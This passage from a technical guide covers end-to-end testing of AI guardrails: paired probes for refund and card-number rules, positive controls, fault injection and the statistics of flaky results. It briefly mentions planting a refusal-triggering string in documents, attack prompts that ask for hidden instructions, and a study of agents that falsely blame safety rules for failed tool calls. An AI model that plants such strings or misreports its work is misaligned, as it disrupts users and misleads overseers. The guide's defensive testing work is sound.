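The table matches some of the shop's possible faults with the easiest check likely to find each one. The matches are judgments, since none of these studies compares the effort needed to find a fault at each level.

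| Fault | Cheapest check likely to find it | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The refund limit is wrong | Unit test | An example close to the limit |
| A crash in the approval queue lets refunds through | Static checker, or a unit test with a mock that fails | Coverage of every error handler |
| The queue's answer has a form that the refund code doesn't expect | Contract test | Both teams using the same contract |
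| A new version of the agent chooses the wrong tool | Check on recorded runs | New recordings from that version |
| One component overrides another's filter settings | Integration test | The configuration used in production |
| One server has an old copy of the rule | Automatic comparison of the servers' settings | A complete list of servers |
| The phone app never calls the output filter | End-to-end test | Someone remembering to test the phone app |

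Fowler advises engineers who find a bug through a high-level test to reproduce it in a unit test before fixing it, so that a quick test will catch the bug if it returns. Judging by the 77% figure from Yuan and colleagues, this will often be possible, at least if the "unit test" may start several real processes. It wouldn't help with the phone app, because the output filter's code contains no bug to reproduce. The shop would still have to send a dummy card number through the app itself occasionally.

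## How is an end-to-end test of enforcement built?

The shop's engineers can send a dummy card number through the phone app in a minute, but a reply without the number would be hard to interpret. The output filter may have removed the number, the input filter may have masked it, or the model may not have repeated it. The engineers need a test that distinguishes these cases, and they can build one in seven steps.

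### 1. State the rule as an observable outcome

The engineers first have to specify what the shop's records would contain if the rule had worked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of its environment afterwards. A booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

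Suppose a customer asks for a $250 refund that nobody has approved. If the shop enforces its rule, the payment account shows no money going to that customer, the approval queue contains a pending request, and the log has an entry for the held refund. If the shop enforces the card rule, no data reaching the customer's device contains the card number. Some chat windows show text first and redact it later, so a test that checks only the finished conversation would miss a number that stayed on the screen for two seconds.

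The log needs a separate check because a system can block something without reporting it. *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts* (Bansal, 2026), a post on a Microsoft support forum, describes a filter that blocked known jailbreaks while the company's security monitoring showed no alerts, even after several days of testing. This is one user's report, and the replies didn't establish a cause.

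Alerts can also be slow. Microsoft documents a harmless address that triggers a test alert for its web hosting service, and the alert takes about two to four hours to appear. A test that checked for the alert after a minute would wrongly report a failure.

### 2. List every way into the system

If the shop uses two models in two regions on each of its three surfaces, with streaming on or off, there are 24 combinations. The engineers may not be able to test them all, but they should list them all before choosing which to test.

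Testers should list the places that use the model by finding every credential that can call the model server, rather than by reading the filter's configuration. The configuration includes only the places where somebody remembered to attach the filter, but the phone app, for example, needs a credential whether or not it has a filter.

One surface can contain several routes. API7, which makes gateway software, warns that its guardrails don't apply to file uploads and downloads, even if the operator has set them to fail closed. The usage records for these requests have empty guardrail result fields, and nothing marks the check as missing. If the shop lets customers upload receipts, it should list uploads separately from chat messages.

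The list should include regions because a vendor may not offer every feature everywhere. According to Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, the parts of Google's filtering service are available in different locations. The service can also inspect content with or without blocking it, so the engineers should note which mode each region uses.

Each probe should record which model replied, because a customer could receive an answer from a backup model that the shop has never tested. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* recommends that developers automatically retry a refused request on another Claude model.

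### 3. Choose a harmless input that should certainly trigger the check

Antivirus companies solved a similar problem in the early 1990s. Customers wanted to check that their scanners were running, but nobody wanted to send them real viruses. EICAR, a European antivirus research institute, published a harmless file that most scanners are programmed to treat as a virus. The file is 68 characters long, short enough for a helpdesk worker to read out over the telephone. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

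*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the antivirus testing standards body AMTSO, explains that detecting the file shows only that a scanner is installed and running, not that it is well configured or can detect any real virus. That result is still useful for an enforcement test, because the engineers want to know whether the check is connected. They can separately measure, with less effort, how well it recognizes difficult cases.

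EICAR also offers the file inside a zip archive, and inside a zip archive nested in another, to show how many layers of archive a scanner checks. The shop could similarly try its dummy card number in a plain reply, in a table and in a file that the assistant creates.

Some AI vendors have provided their own triggers. Swift (2025), in *Defender for AI services*, presents a Microsoft notebook that safely simulates a jailbreak, a phishing link and a suspicious client program, and calls it "the EICAR test for AI workloads". The notebook checks whether three kinds of alert appear. Four months later, Bansal asked for a way to test the alerts, and neither reply on the forum mentioned the notebook.

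In 2025, Anthropic documented a string that made Claude's service return a refusal, so that developers could check how their applications handled one. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an attacker could also hide the string in a document or a support ticket, and Claude would refuse to continue for as long as the string stayed in the conversation. The string had stopped working by May 2026, so any test that relied on it would have needed a new trigger.

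The shop can avoid this dependence by choosing its own triggers. For the refund rule, an ordinary complaint about a $250 test order is enough. For the card rule, the engineers can use 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies publish for testing. It has the right length and passes the arithmetic check for real card numbers. A filter might be set to ignore such a well-known number, so the engineers should first confirm in a unit test that theirs flags it.

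If a customer types the card number, the input filter may mask it before the model receives it, leaving nothing for the output filter to catch. The engineers can avoid this by asking the assistant to write the digit 4 followed by fifteen 1s, so that the card number appears only in the correct reply. They can also put the number in the delivery notes of a test order and ask about the order. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends planting data in this way, using invented identifiers in realistic formats.

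The shop shouldn't write code that recognizes its test inputs and treats them specially. AMTSO describes a worm that many scanners at first mistook for the harmless EICAR test file because it began with the EICAR string.

### 4. Enter where users enter

In July 2026, the software company Red Hat published a guide to testing live agents without mocks. The engineer keeps a file of queries, each listed with the tools the agent should call and the words its answer should contain. A program sends each query to the agent over the network and compares the results with the file. For example, the agent should call no tools in response to "Hello". This test would catch an update that made the agent search the web whenever someone greeted it, which unit tests with a mock model would miss.

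These tests call the agent's programming interface directly, bypassing any chat window or phone app. If the phone app connects to the model server at a different address, as the shop's does, the tests would not use the faulty connection. The engineers should therefore run the real app on a simulated phone, sign in as a test customer and type the complaint. Replaying the app's recorded network requests would be easier, as long as someone keeps the recordings up to date.

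The assistant may ask a question before it requests the refund, so the test needs a way to answer. According to Anthropic's guide, tests of conversational agents often use a second model to play the customer. For the shop, a fixed reply such as "Yes, please refund the full amount" is probably enough, with a limit of five turns.

Each probe should start a new conversation about a new order. Anthropic found that Claude did better on some internal tests because it could read what earlier attempts had left behind. At the shop, an old approval could let a later refund through. That is a real fault in `run_refund`, but it should have its own test. In that test, a manager approves $250 and the customer then asks for $900 on the same order.

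### 5. Check the payment records, not the assistant's words

The assistant might say that it has held the refund after paying it, or cite a rule that had nothing to do with the result. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) audits agents for the second problem. The researchers sent 30 routine office requests and replaced the tools' results with empty or incomplete ones that still carried the usual success code. An agent that then blames a safety restriction is giving a false explanation, but a test that searches replies for phrases like "I'm not allowed to" would count it as enforcement.

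Checking an agent's tool calls is better than checking its words. An example test in Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* checks that an agent called the search tool and ignores how it phrased the answer. Red Hat checks both, because an agent can say "I can't do that" and still make the call. But a tool call is only a request. For an enforcement test, the best result is that the model requests the forbidden refund and the runtime holds it. If the model never requests the refund, the money stays in the account, but the test hasn't exercised the rule.

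| Did the refund request reach the runtime? | Did money leave the account? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The runtime held the refund |
| Yes | Yes | Enforcement failed |
| No | No | No verdict, because nothing tested the rule |
| No | Yes | Enforcement failed, and the money took another route |

Many test frameworks would count the third row as a pass. *Veritas* (2026) is a system that writes programs to check agents' work. These programs can return "no verdict" as well as pass or fail. On one benchmark, they receive the messages and the database contents before and after the agent's attempt.

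The checker should also be independent of the assistant. In *StateAct* (2026), the program that checks an agent's work can read the task and inspect the machine, but it never receives the agent's account of what happened. The shop could give its checker read-only access to the payment provider's records. The checker shouldn't use the assistant's order tool to check whether a refund exists, since that tool might be faulty.

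A test that looks only for the right final state can miss duplicated work. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested an agent in a simulator where tools sometimes finished a job but reported a timeout. At the highest fault level, an agent that simply retried failed calls recorded an invoice correctly in 96% of 25 runs but duplicated some of its work in 76%. The shop's checker should therefore add up all payments to the test customer, including any from a cancelled order, instead of looking for one refund.

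Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also have their checker return "unknown" when the records may not be up to date. This matters for the shop because a held refund and a slow one look the same at first. The test can send a permitted refund after the forbidden one and wait for the permitted one to arrive. The forbidden refund would probably have arrived by then too if it hadn't been held, but checking again the next day takes almost no effort.

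### 6. Pair each forbidden request with a permitted one

A test of enforcement needs to include permitted refunds as well as forbidden ones. A test of forbidden refunds alone would show perfect enforcement if the payment service were down or the assistant refused every customer. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem with web search in its Claude app. Testing only whether the model searched when it should could have produced a model that searched for almost everything, so the team also tested questions that needed no search.

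The two requests should differ in as few ways as possible. A $150 refund is permitted, but it differs from the forbidden one in amount, and some other limit might apply. A $250 refund that a test manager has approved is a closer match. In pseudocode, with the details of each surface left out, the paired test looks like this:

```python
def probe(surface, approved):
    order = new_test_order(amount_usd=250)
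    if approved:
        approve_as_test_manager(order)
    surface.new_conversation(order.customer).ask_for_refund(order)
    return order

def test_refund_rule(surface):
    forbidden = probe(surface, approved=False)
    permitted = probe(surface, approved=True)
    wait_for_payment(permitted, at_most="1 hour")

    if payment_records.total_paid(forbidden.customer) > 0:
        return "FAIL: paid without approval"
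    if payment_records.total_paid(permitted.customer) != 250:
        return "NO VERDICT: permitted refund did not arrive"
    if not approval_queue.has_pending(forbidden):
        return "NO VERDICT: request never reached the rule"
    if not log.has_held_refund(forbidden):
        return "FAIL: refund held but not logged"
    return "PASS"
```

Each order has its own test customer, so the totals don't mix. The test checks for unapproved payments first because any such payment is a failure, whatever else happened. The test could expose several of the faults described earlier, including a policy engine left in logging mode and the faulty approval queue.

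The card rule needs a similar pair of conversations. In one, the tester asks for a 4 followed by fifteen 1s, and in the other, a 4 followed by five 1s, which isn't a card number. The test saves every piece of data the device receives, joins the pieces, removes spaces and dashes, and searches for the full number. If the short number arrives and the long one doesn't, the filter may have worked, or the model may have miscounted or declined. The final step can help rule out those last two explanations.

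### 7. Show that the test can fail, then break the filter

Tkxel's *Our AI Passed Every Safety Test. We Still Had a Massive Problem* (2026) shows what can happen without this step. It's a vendor's first-hand account on a page that also advertises its services, so the details are unconfirmed. Tkxel had built an assistant that took catering orders for company events. Its safety suite had eight attack prompts. One asked for the assistant's hidden instructions, another contained a dummy card number, and a third asked whether the assistant was human. The assistant passed all eight.

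The assistant opened every conversation with a fixed welcome message and didn't call the model until the second turn. Seven of the eight prompts arrived on the first turn, so they received only the greeting, and those tests passed because the greeting contained no card number. Tkxel says it found this while auditing the suite for a different problem, which was that it ran each attack only once.

A permitted request would have exposed the mistake, since a customer asking for 25 vegan lunches on the first turn would also have received only a greeting. A positive control, which is a probe whose correct result the tester knows in advance, would have exposed it too. The most convincing control is to switch off the rule in staging, the shop's test copy of its system, and run the same test again, which should now fail. If Tkxel had removed all its safeguards and rerun its tests, seven would still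 have passed, and the engineers would have known that those seven were faulty.

For the card rule, the engineers would turn off the output filter in staging and send the same message about fifteen 1s. If the full number arrives, they know the model can write it and their search can find it. A clean reply with the filter on is then much better evidence that the filter works. They should repeat this control whenever the model changes, because a new model may answer differently.

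Engineers should also test what happens when the check itself breaks. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* advises that safety-critical guardrails fail closed, while checks on tone or formatting may fail open. A "fail closed" setting doesn't prove that the system does so, and the only way to be sure is to break something deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the use of fault injection on live systems to Netflix, which caused failures in its own service to see whether it could cope.

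tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a personal blog post, suggests several faults to consider, including timeouts, lack of memory, exhausted quotas and faulty updates. It also warns that teams often give a filter much less capacity than the main model, so a busy day can break it without any help from the testers. Lost permissions are another good choice. *Model Armor*, the documentation for a command-line tool that uses Google's filter, describes what happens if the filter answers "permission denied": the tool prints a warning and carries on.

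A system may handle errors separately at each point where it runs a check. cdot65's *Fail modes* documents a plugin that connects agents to a security scanner and has separate error-handling code for replies and tool calls. A team using such a plugin should make the scanner fail once during a reply and once during a tool call, because passing one test doesn't show that the other handler works.

The shop can add a small program between the tool runtime and the approval queue that corrupts the queue's answers on demand. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a similar program for agents and their tools. That program requires no changes to the agent and can produce permanent, brief or intermittent faults. It injects nothing by default, and it labels each false response so that engineers can recognize it later. The shop should copy both precautions.

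```python
def test_the_refund_test(staging):
    with staging.refund_rule_off():
        assert test_refund_rule(staging.chat) == "FAIL: paid without approval"

    for fault in ["no answer", "late answer", "permission denied", "empty answer"]:
        with staging.approval_queue_broken(fault):
            order = probe(staging.chat, approved=False)
            wait_for_payments()
            assert staging.runtime_received_refund_call(order)
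            assert payment_records.total_paid(order.customer) == 0
```

The first part checks the test, and the second checks the shop's system. The line about the runtime is needed because, if the model never requests the refund, a broken queue will appear to fail closed. After each fault, the engineers should send a permitted refund to confirm that the system has recovered.

### When to run the tests

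Zhou's framework organizes this work by dividing an AI feature into three layers: the guardrails, the software that assembles prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding application with its user interface and logs. Engineers aim each test at the layer most responsible for a risk, while allowing for faults that involve several layers. Zhou developed the framework from published research and experience with an assistant in clinical trial software.

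The framework calls for unit tests during development, larger batches of tests on staging, realistic scenarios before release, and repeated tests of the live system afterwards. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organizations, and it sets no numerical thresholds. Still, the layering is sensible, and it fits the shop's tests well:

| When | What the shop runs | What a failure should trigger |
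|---|---|---|
| On every code change | Unit tests and contract tests | Block the change |
| Before a release, on staging | The paired tests on every surface, with the rule on, off and broken | Block the release |
| During a canary release | The paired tests, sent to the servers with the new version | Stop the rollout and restore the old version |
| Continuously, on the live system | One pair per rule on each surface | Switch off the affected tool and start an investigation |

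Red Hat similarly runs unit tests on every change and tests the live agent each night. Tests on staging can be the most thorough, since engineers can break things there without affecting customers. But staging may have different settings from production, so tests there can't replace the live probes.

During a canary release, most ordinary probes would test only the old version, so engineers need a way to direct probes to the new servers. Each result should record which version answered. For riskier features, Zhou recommends deciding before a limited rollout what results would stop it. This is easier than deciding on release day, when people want to continue.

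Zhou also wants the main tests rerun whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or the document collection changes substantially. The shop should add reruns after changes to routing, filter settings, permissions and surfaces. A routine load-balancing change worsened Anthropic's 2025 routing error, and Zhou's list wouldn't have triggered a new test after it.

Continuous tests catch unannounced changes. If the shop probes each surface every hour, it should find a filter missing from every server within an hour or two. A filter missing from only a few servers could take much longer to find, depending on how many probes the shop sends.

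### What an alarm should trigger

Zhou warns that good tests may have no effect unless the organization has decided in advance which results block a release, require a review or start an incident response. For the shop, an unapproved payment should immediately switch off automatic refunds on that surface, and the engineers should undo any recent change to the system.

They should then look for real customers who received unapproved refunds since the last passing test. Frequent testing shortens this search, which is another reason to do it. If the test last passed an hour ago, they have far fewer refunds to check than if it last passed in the spring. After the repair, they should run the same probe again. Swift also recommends this, and then adding the fix to the standard configuration so that the next deployment includes it.

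A result of "no verdict" shouldn't shut anything down, since the assistant may only have asked an unexpected question. But if a surface gives no verdict for a whole day, the shop has stopped testing it, and someone should investigate. Someone should also investigate if results stop arriving, because a monitoring program that alerts only on failures would send no alert if the tests themselves had crashed.

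Monitoring based on error rates may also miss blocked requests. According to Anthropic's current documentation, when its classifiers stop a reply, the response still carries the ordinary success code, and a separate field marks the refusal. A refusal written by the model itself is ordinary text without that mark. The shop should count marked refusals separately. A sudden fall to zero would be worth checking because it could mean the classifiers have stopped running.

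The alarm also needs testing. Tkxel found that its system saved the safety results after every run but never read them. When the engineers compared a version that resisted an attack with one that did not, the system reported no changes. A comparison rule borrowed from its quality tests would also have treated a higher rate of safety failures as an improvement. The company then added 20 tests of the test framework. During the staging test with the refund rule switched off, the shop can check its alarm by confirming that the failure reaches the engineer on duty.

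## How many probes are enough, and how should flaky results be read?

A clean result from an hourly probe may mean that the shop's filter is running on every server, or only that the probe missed the one server without it. How strongly the result suggests that the filter is running everywhere depends on how many probes the shop has sent and what share of requests a fault would affect.

### The chance of finding a partial fault

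Suppose a fault affects a share p of requests at random, and any probe that encounters the fault reveals it. One probe misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For at least a 95% chance of finding the fault, the tester sets (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solves for n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

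The table applies this to the shares of misrouted requests in Anthropic's 2025 incident.

| Share of requests affected | Probes for a 95% chance | Time at one probe an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 18 | 18 hours |
| 0.8% | 373 | 16 days |
| 0.18% | 1,663 | 10 weeks |
| 0.0004% | About 749,000 | 85 years |

Hourly probes could have worked well on Anthropic's own service if they could recognize a wrong server. If the share of misrouted requests stayed at 0.8% for the 24 days before it rose, there was a 99% chance that at least one hourly probe would reach a wrong server in that time. At 0.0004%, no realistic number of probes is enough, and an operator worried about faults that rare has to compare the servers' settings instead.

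Testers need far fewer probes if they can choose which server each one reaches. If one of the shop's ten servers has an old copy of the refund rule, they need 29 random probes for a 95% chance of finding it, but only ten to be certain of finding it if they send one to each server. They still need to send some probes through the load balancer, because the directed ones bypass it.

A probe counts only if it produces a verdict. If the assistant requests the refund in half of the test conversations, finding a fault that occurs 0.8% of the time takes about 750 conversations instead of 373.

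The same arithmetic shows how large a fault could still be after a run of clean results. If n probes all pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean probes, the limit is about 3% of requests, and after 300 it is about 1%. The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples. For 20 probes it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 13.9%.

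The 95% means that if the true share were above the limit, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. The result applies only to the system as it was during the probes, so a clean run in July is no evidence of how the system behaves after a routing change in August.

### Counting conversations instead of messages

The formula assumes that each probe has an independent chance of encountering the fault. With sticky routing, this isn't true of messages in the same conversation.

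Suppose a tester sends 400 messages to look for a fault on servers that handle 0.8% of traffic. If the messages were independent, the chance of finding the fault would be 96%. If the tester instead sends them as 20 conversations of 20 messages each, and every conversation stays on one server, the chance falls to 15% because there are only 20 independent draws. The rule of three must also use the number of conversations, so with no failures, the upper limit is about 15% of conversations (3/20), not 0.75% of messages (3/400).

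Even separate conversations may not be independent. If the load balancer assigns servers by account or network address, probes from one test account could keep reaching the same server. The shop should vary the account, the address and the region, and record which server answered each probe. If 300 probes reached only two of the ten servers, the engineers know almost nothing about the other eight.

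The timing of probes also affects which failures they catch. If a filter fails for ten minutes at a random time, one probe every minute will catch the outage. Sending the same 60 probes together at the start of each hour gives only about a one-in-six chance of catching it. Some faults also depend on load, as Anthropic's compiler bug did, so a team that probes only at night might never see them.

### Why a test passes and then fails

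A flaky test both passes and fails on unchanged software. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that tests of AI agents are often flaky because the model's answers and tool calls vary. Other causes are unrelated to AI. In comments under Google Testing Blog's *Where do our flaky tests come from* (2017), the post's author mentions random numbers, timeouts, and parallel parts of a program finishing in an unexpected order.

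| Cause | Example in the refund test | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The assistant asks a question instead of requesting the refund | The runtime receives no refund request |
| Numerical differences | The same, even with random sampling off | Identical requests get different wording |
| Timeout | The permitted refund arrives after the test stops waiting | The payment appears later |
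| Shared state | Two tests use the same customer, and one counts the other's refund | The problem disappears with a new customer |
| Changed outside tool | The payment provider renames a field | Many tests change on the same day |
| Intermittent enforcement fault | One server pays without approval | Money leaves the account, often through the same server or at similar times |

Random sampling is the most familiar of these causes. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server usually picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the server always picks the most likely token, so the same request should produce the same reply each time.

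Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported in September 2025 that a large open-weight model gave 80 different replies when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

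The same probe can get different replies because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A model server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that token. The reply to a probe can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

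Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order didn't depend on the batch, and all 1,000 replies became identical. This made the server slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning.

vLLM and SGLang, another program for running models, now have deterministic modes based on this idea, but these don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tried four configurations of the two modes. With one small Gemma model, all four sometimes gave different values for the numbers from which the server picks the next token. The researchers' own engine, which they partly verified with proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

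The slowdown caused by deterministic modes has shrunk quickly. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that one request needing a deterministic reply could cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this was why operators mostly used these modes for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) later raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the usual deterministic method. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the delay per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times that of an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes.

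Xin and colleagues also measured how often server load changes a model's final answer. They gave two models 1,319 school maths problems on an ordinary SGLang server at three levels of load. The text changed with the load on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. A test that compares wording would have been flaky on 37% to 60% of these problems, while one that compares final answers would have been flaky on 1% to 3%. This is another reason for the shop to check its payment records rather than the assistant's phrasing.

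A deterministic model would help the shop's engineers find the cause of a flaky result, because any variation would have to come from outside the model, such as from routing or the filter. But it would also make each repeated probe follow the same path, while real customers word their requests in thousands of ways, so the engineers should vary the wording of their probes.

### How common flaky results are

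The best-known figures for ordinary software come from Google and are now ten years old. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. Of the changes from passing to failing, 84% involved a flaky test. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so around 15 would fail on a typical run because of flakiness, and developers often ignored real failures that appeared alongside them.

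AI agents vary much more. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on 50 professional tasks, five times each under identical conditions. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks changed score band (pass, partial or fail) between runs. In a larger set of runs with one agent, 24 tasks passed at least once but only 12 passed every time. These rates are also unstable. The agent with the 46% figure varied on only 25% of tasks in the larger set, from which the researchers had drawn the 50.

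Newer models are still inconsistent on hard work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 36 tasks and in all five on 15. Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 tasks and all five times on 9. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an older computer-use agent that succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

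These figures probably overstate how much a refund probe would vary, since requesting a refund is far easier than the tasks in these benchmarks. They also measure whether an agent finishes its work, not whether a safety rule holds. In the shop's tests, most of this variation should appear as "no verdict" results. It should not explain an unapproved payment, because the refund rule is ordinary code that should hold any unapproved refund however the assistant behaves.

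### Retries that hide faults

Teams often rerun flaky tests. Micco describes an option at Google that lets developers mark a test as flaky, so that the test reports a failure only if it fails three times in a row.

Reporting a fault only when all three attempts fail would be a serious mistake for an enforcement test. If a fault affects 16% of requests and the attempts are independent, all three fail only 0.4% of the time (0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16). An hourly test would report the fault after about six hours on average without retries, but after about ten days with them. With retries, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would produce a report in about one test out of two million.

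*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) scores repeated attempts at a task in two ways: pass@3 counts the task as a success if any of three attempts succeeds, while pass^3 requires all three to succeed. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best one. Pass^3 is the right measure for enforcement, because if one refund that should have been held goes through, holding the next two doesn't recover the money.

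Red Hat's method for testing live agents falls between the two. It runs each query eight times by default and passes the agent if the success rate reaches a threshold such as 85%, which requires at least seven successes. Red Hat expects some false failures near the threshold and suggests loosening the threshold if false failures exceed about 5%. This method is reasonable for checking whether an agent picks the right search tool. If the shop used it for the refund rule, a fault affecting 16% of requests would pass the test 63% of the time.

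The shop can safely retry a probe that gave no verdict, as long as it records every attempt. It should be more careful about discarding failures as "infrastructure problems". Sediqin and colleagues exclude runs in which, for example, the test machine failed or the account ran out of credit, which makes sense because they are measuring the agent. But if the approval queue times out and the shop's runtime pays the refund anyway, the timeout is part of the enforcement failure. The engineers should discard a run only if it shows nothing about the rule, not just because a server broke.

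Repeating a failed probe can help locate a fault, but the failure still counts even if every repeat passes. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, there is an 85% chance that 20 independent repeats will all pass. Repeats are more useful when they go to the server that handled the failed probe, at a similar time of day and through the same surface.

Some flaky tests do reveal bugs in the product. According to the Google Testing Blog, one team at Google studied previously stable tests whose flakiness it could trace to a specific code change, and in one out of six cases the cause was a bug in production code. Google also had a tool that automatically removed very flaky tests from the release process and filed a bug report. Micco warned that removing them could hide a real fault. If the shop removed its only refund probe for the phone app this way, it would stop testing refunds there.

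### When a working filter fails its test

A test can also fail when enforcement is running normally. If a filter built on a language model catches 95% of the test inputs, one probe in twenty will get past it. With hourly probes, the engineers would receive more than one alarm a day and would probably soon ignore them.

Engineers need fewer probes if they use an input that the filter always catches, such as the plain dummy card number. Suppose the filter is missing from one server in a hundred. With such an input, any miss is a sign of trouble, and 299 probes give a 95% chance of seeing one. With an input that the filter catches only 95% of the time, the engineers have to distinguish a miss rate of 5.95% from the normal 5%. That takes about 6,200 probes if they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of overlooking the fault.

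Another solution is to check the filter's log for a verdict on each probe. A filter that ran leaves a verdict even if it misjudged the message, so a missing verdict means the filter never ran. Engineers can then treat every missing verdict as a failure and measure the filter's accuracy separately. Anthropic concluded after its 2025 incident that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and it developed new ones that distinguish more reliably between working and broken systems.

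### When to raise the alarm

For rules in ordinary code, the shop should tolerate no failures. One unapproved payment is enough to switch off automatic refunds, even after 10,000 clean probes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves safety violations out of an agent's overall average and treats them as hard constraints, because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the rest of the time. The paper also measures consistency, but a consistent agent isn't necessarily safe, since an assistant that failed the refund test every time would get a perfect score.

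A classifier that makes some mistakes needs a threshold instead. The shop might require its filter to catch at least 90% of a fixed set of difficult messages. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes calculating a confidence interval for the true rate and giving one of three verdicts. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. If the filter catches a share r of n messages, the ends of the interval are

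(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the filter catches 95 messages out of 100, the interval runs from 88.8% to 97.8%, so the result is inconclusive. If it catches 190 out of 200, the interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%, and the filter passes.

Running many such tests makes false alarms more likely. If the shop tests 24 combinations of surface, model, region and streaming mode, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 71%. Bhardwaj applies a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. With 24 tests, the most extreme result counts as a failure only if a healthy filter would produce a result that bad or worse at most 0.2% of the time. The rule for unapproved payments doesn't need this correction, since a healthy system never makes an unapproved payment.

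If the engineers probe continuously and recalculate a 95% interval every hour, stopping at the first bad one, they will eventually get a false alarm from a healthy filter. A sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, accounts for repeated looks at the data. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a faulty system than a healthy one.

Suppose a healthy filter misses 5% of test messages. If it disappears from one of ten servers, the overall miss rate rises to 14.5%. With a 5% chance of either kind of error, the test looks like this:

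```python
from math import log

score = 0
for caught in hourly_results():
    if caught:
        score += log(0.855 / 0.95)   # about -0.11
    else:
        score += log(0.145 / 0.05)   # about +1.06

    if score >= log(19):             # 0.95 / 0.05
        raise_alarm()
        break
    if score <= -log(19):            # looks healthy, so start again
        score = 0
```

From a score of zero, three misses in a row raise the alarm, and 28 catches in a row restart the test. If the filter is missing from one server, the alarm comes after about 41 probes on average. A test with a fixed number of probes and the same error rates would need a little over 100. Bhardwaj reports a larger saving, 78%, in experiments with agents, but the saving depends on how far the system's actual rate is from the two rates being compared.

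Because the shop's test keeps restarting, a healthy filter would cause a false alarm about once every seven weeks. Lowering the chance of a false alarm in each round from 5% to 1% would lengthen that interval to more than eight months, but it would also raise the average time to detect the missing filter from 41 hours to about 65. The extra day is probably acceptable for a filter on tone or formatting. For the card rule, the shop would do better to use an input that the filter always catches and respond to the first miss.

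## What does live testing cost, and what harm can it do?

The shop needs 373 probes for a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. If its assistant only chats, each nightly run of 373 probes costs less than $5 in model fees. An agent that uses many tools costs far more to test, and paying people to maintain the tests can easily cost more than the model fees.

### The model's bill

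Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most coding and knowledge work, has a standard price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.2 costs twice as much (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

Suppose each chat probe sends the model 1,500 tokens, including the shop's instructions and the customer's complaint, and the model replies with 300. On Opus 5.5, one probe costs

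1,500 × $4/1,000,000 + 300 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.012

so 373 probes cost $4.48, or about $1,600 a year.

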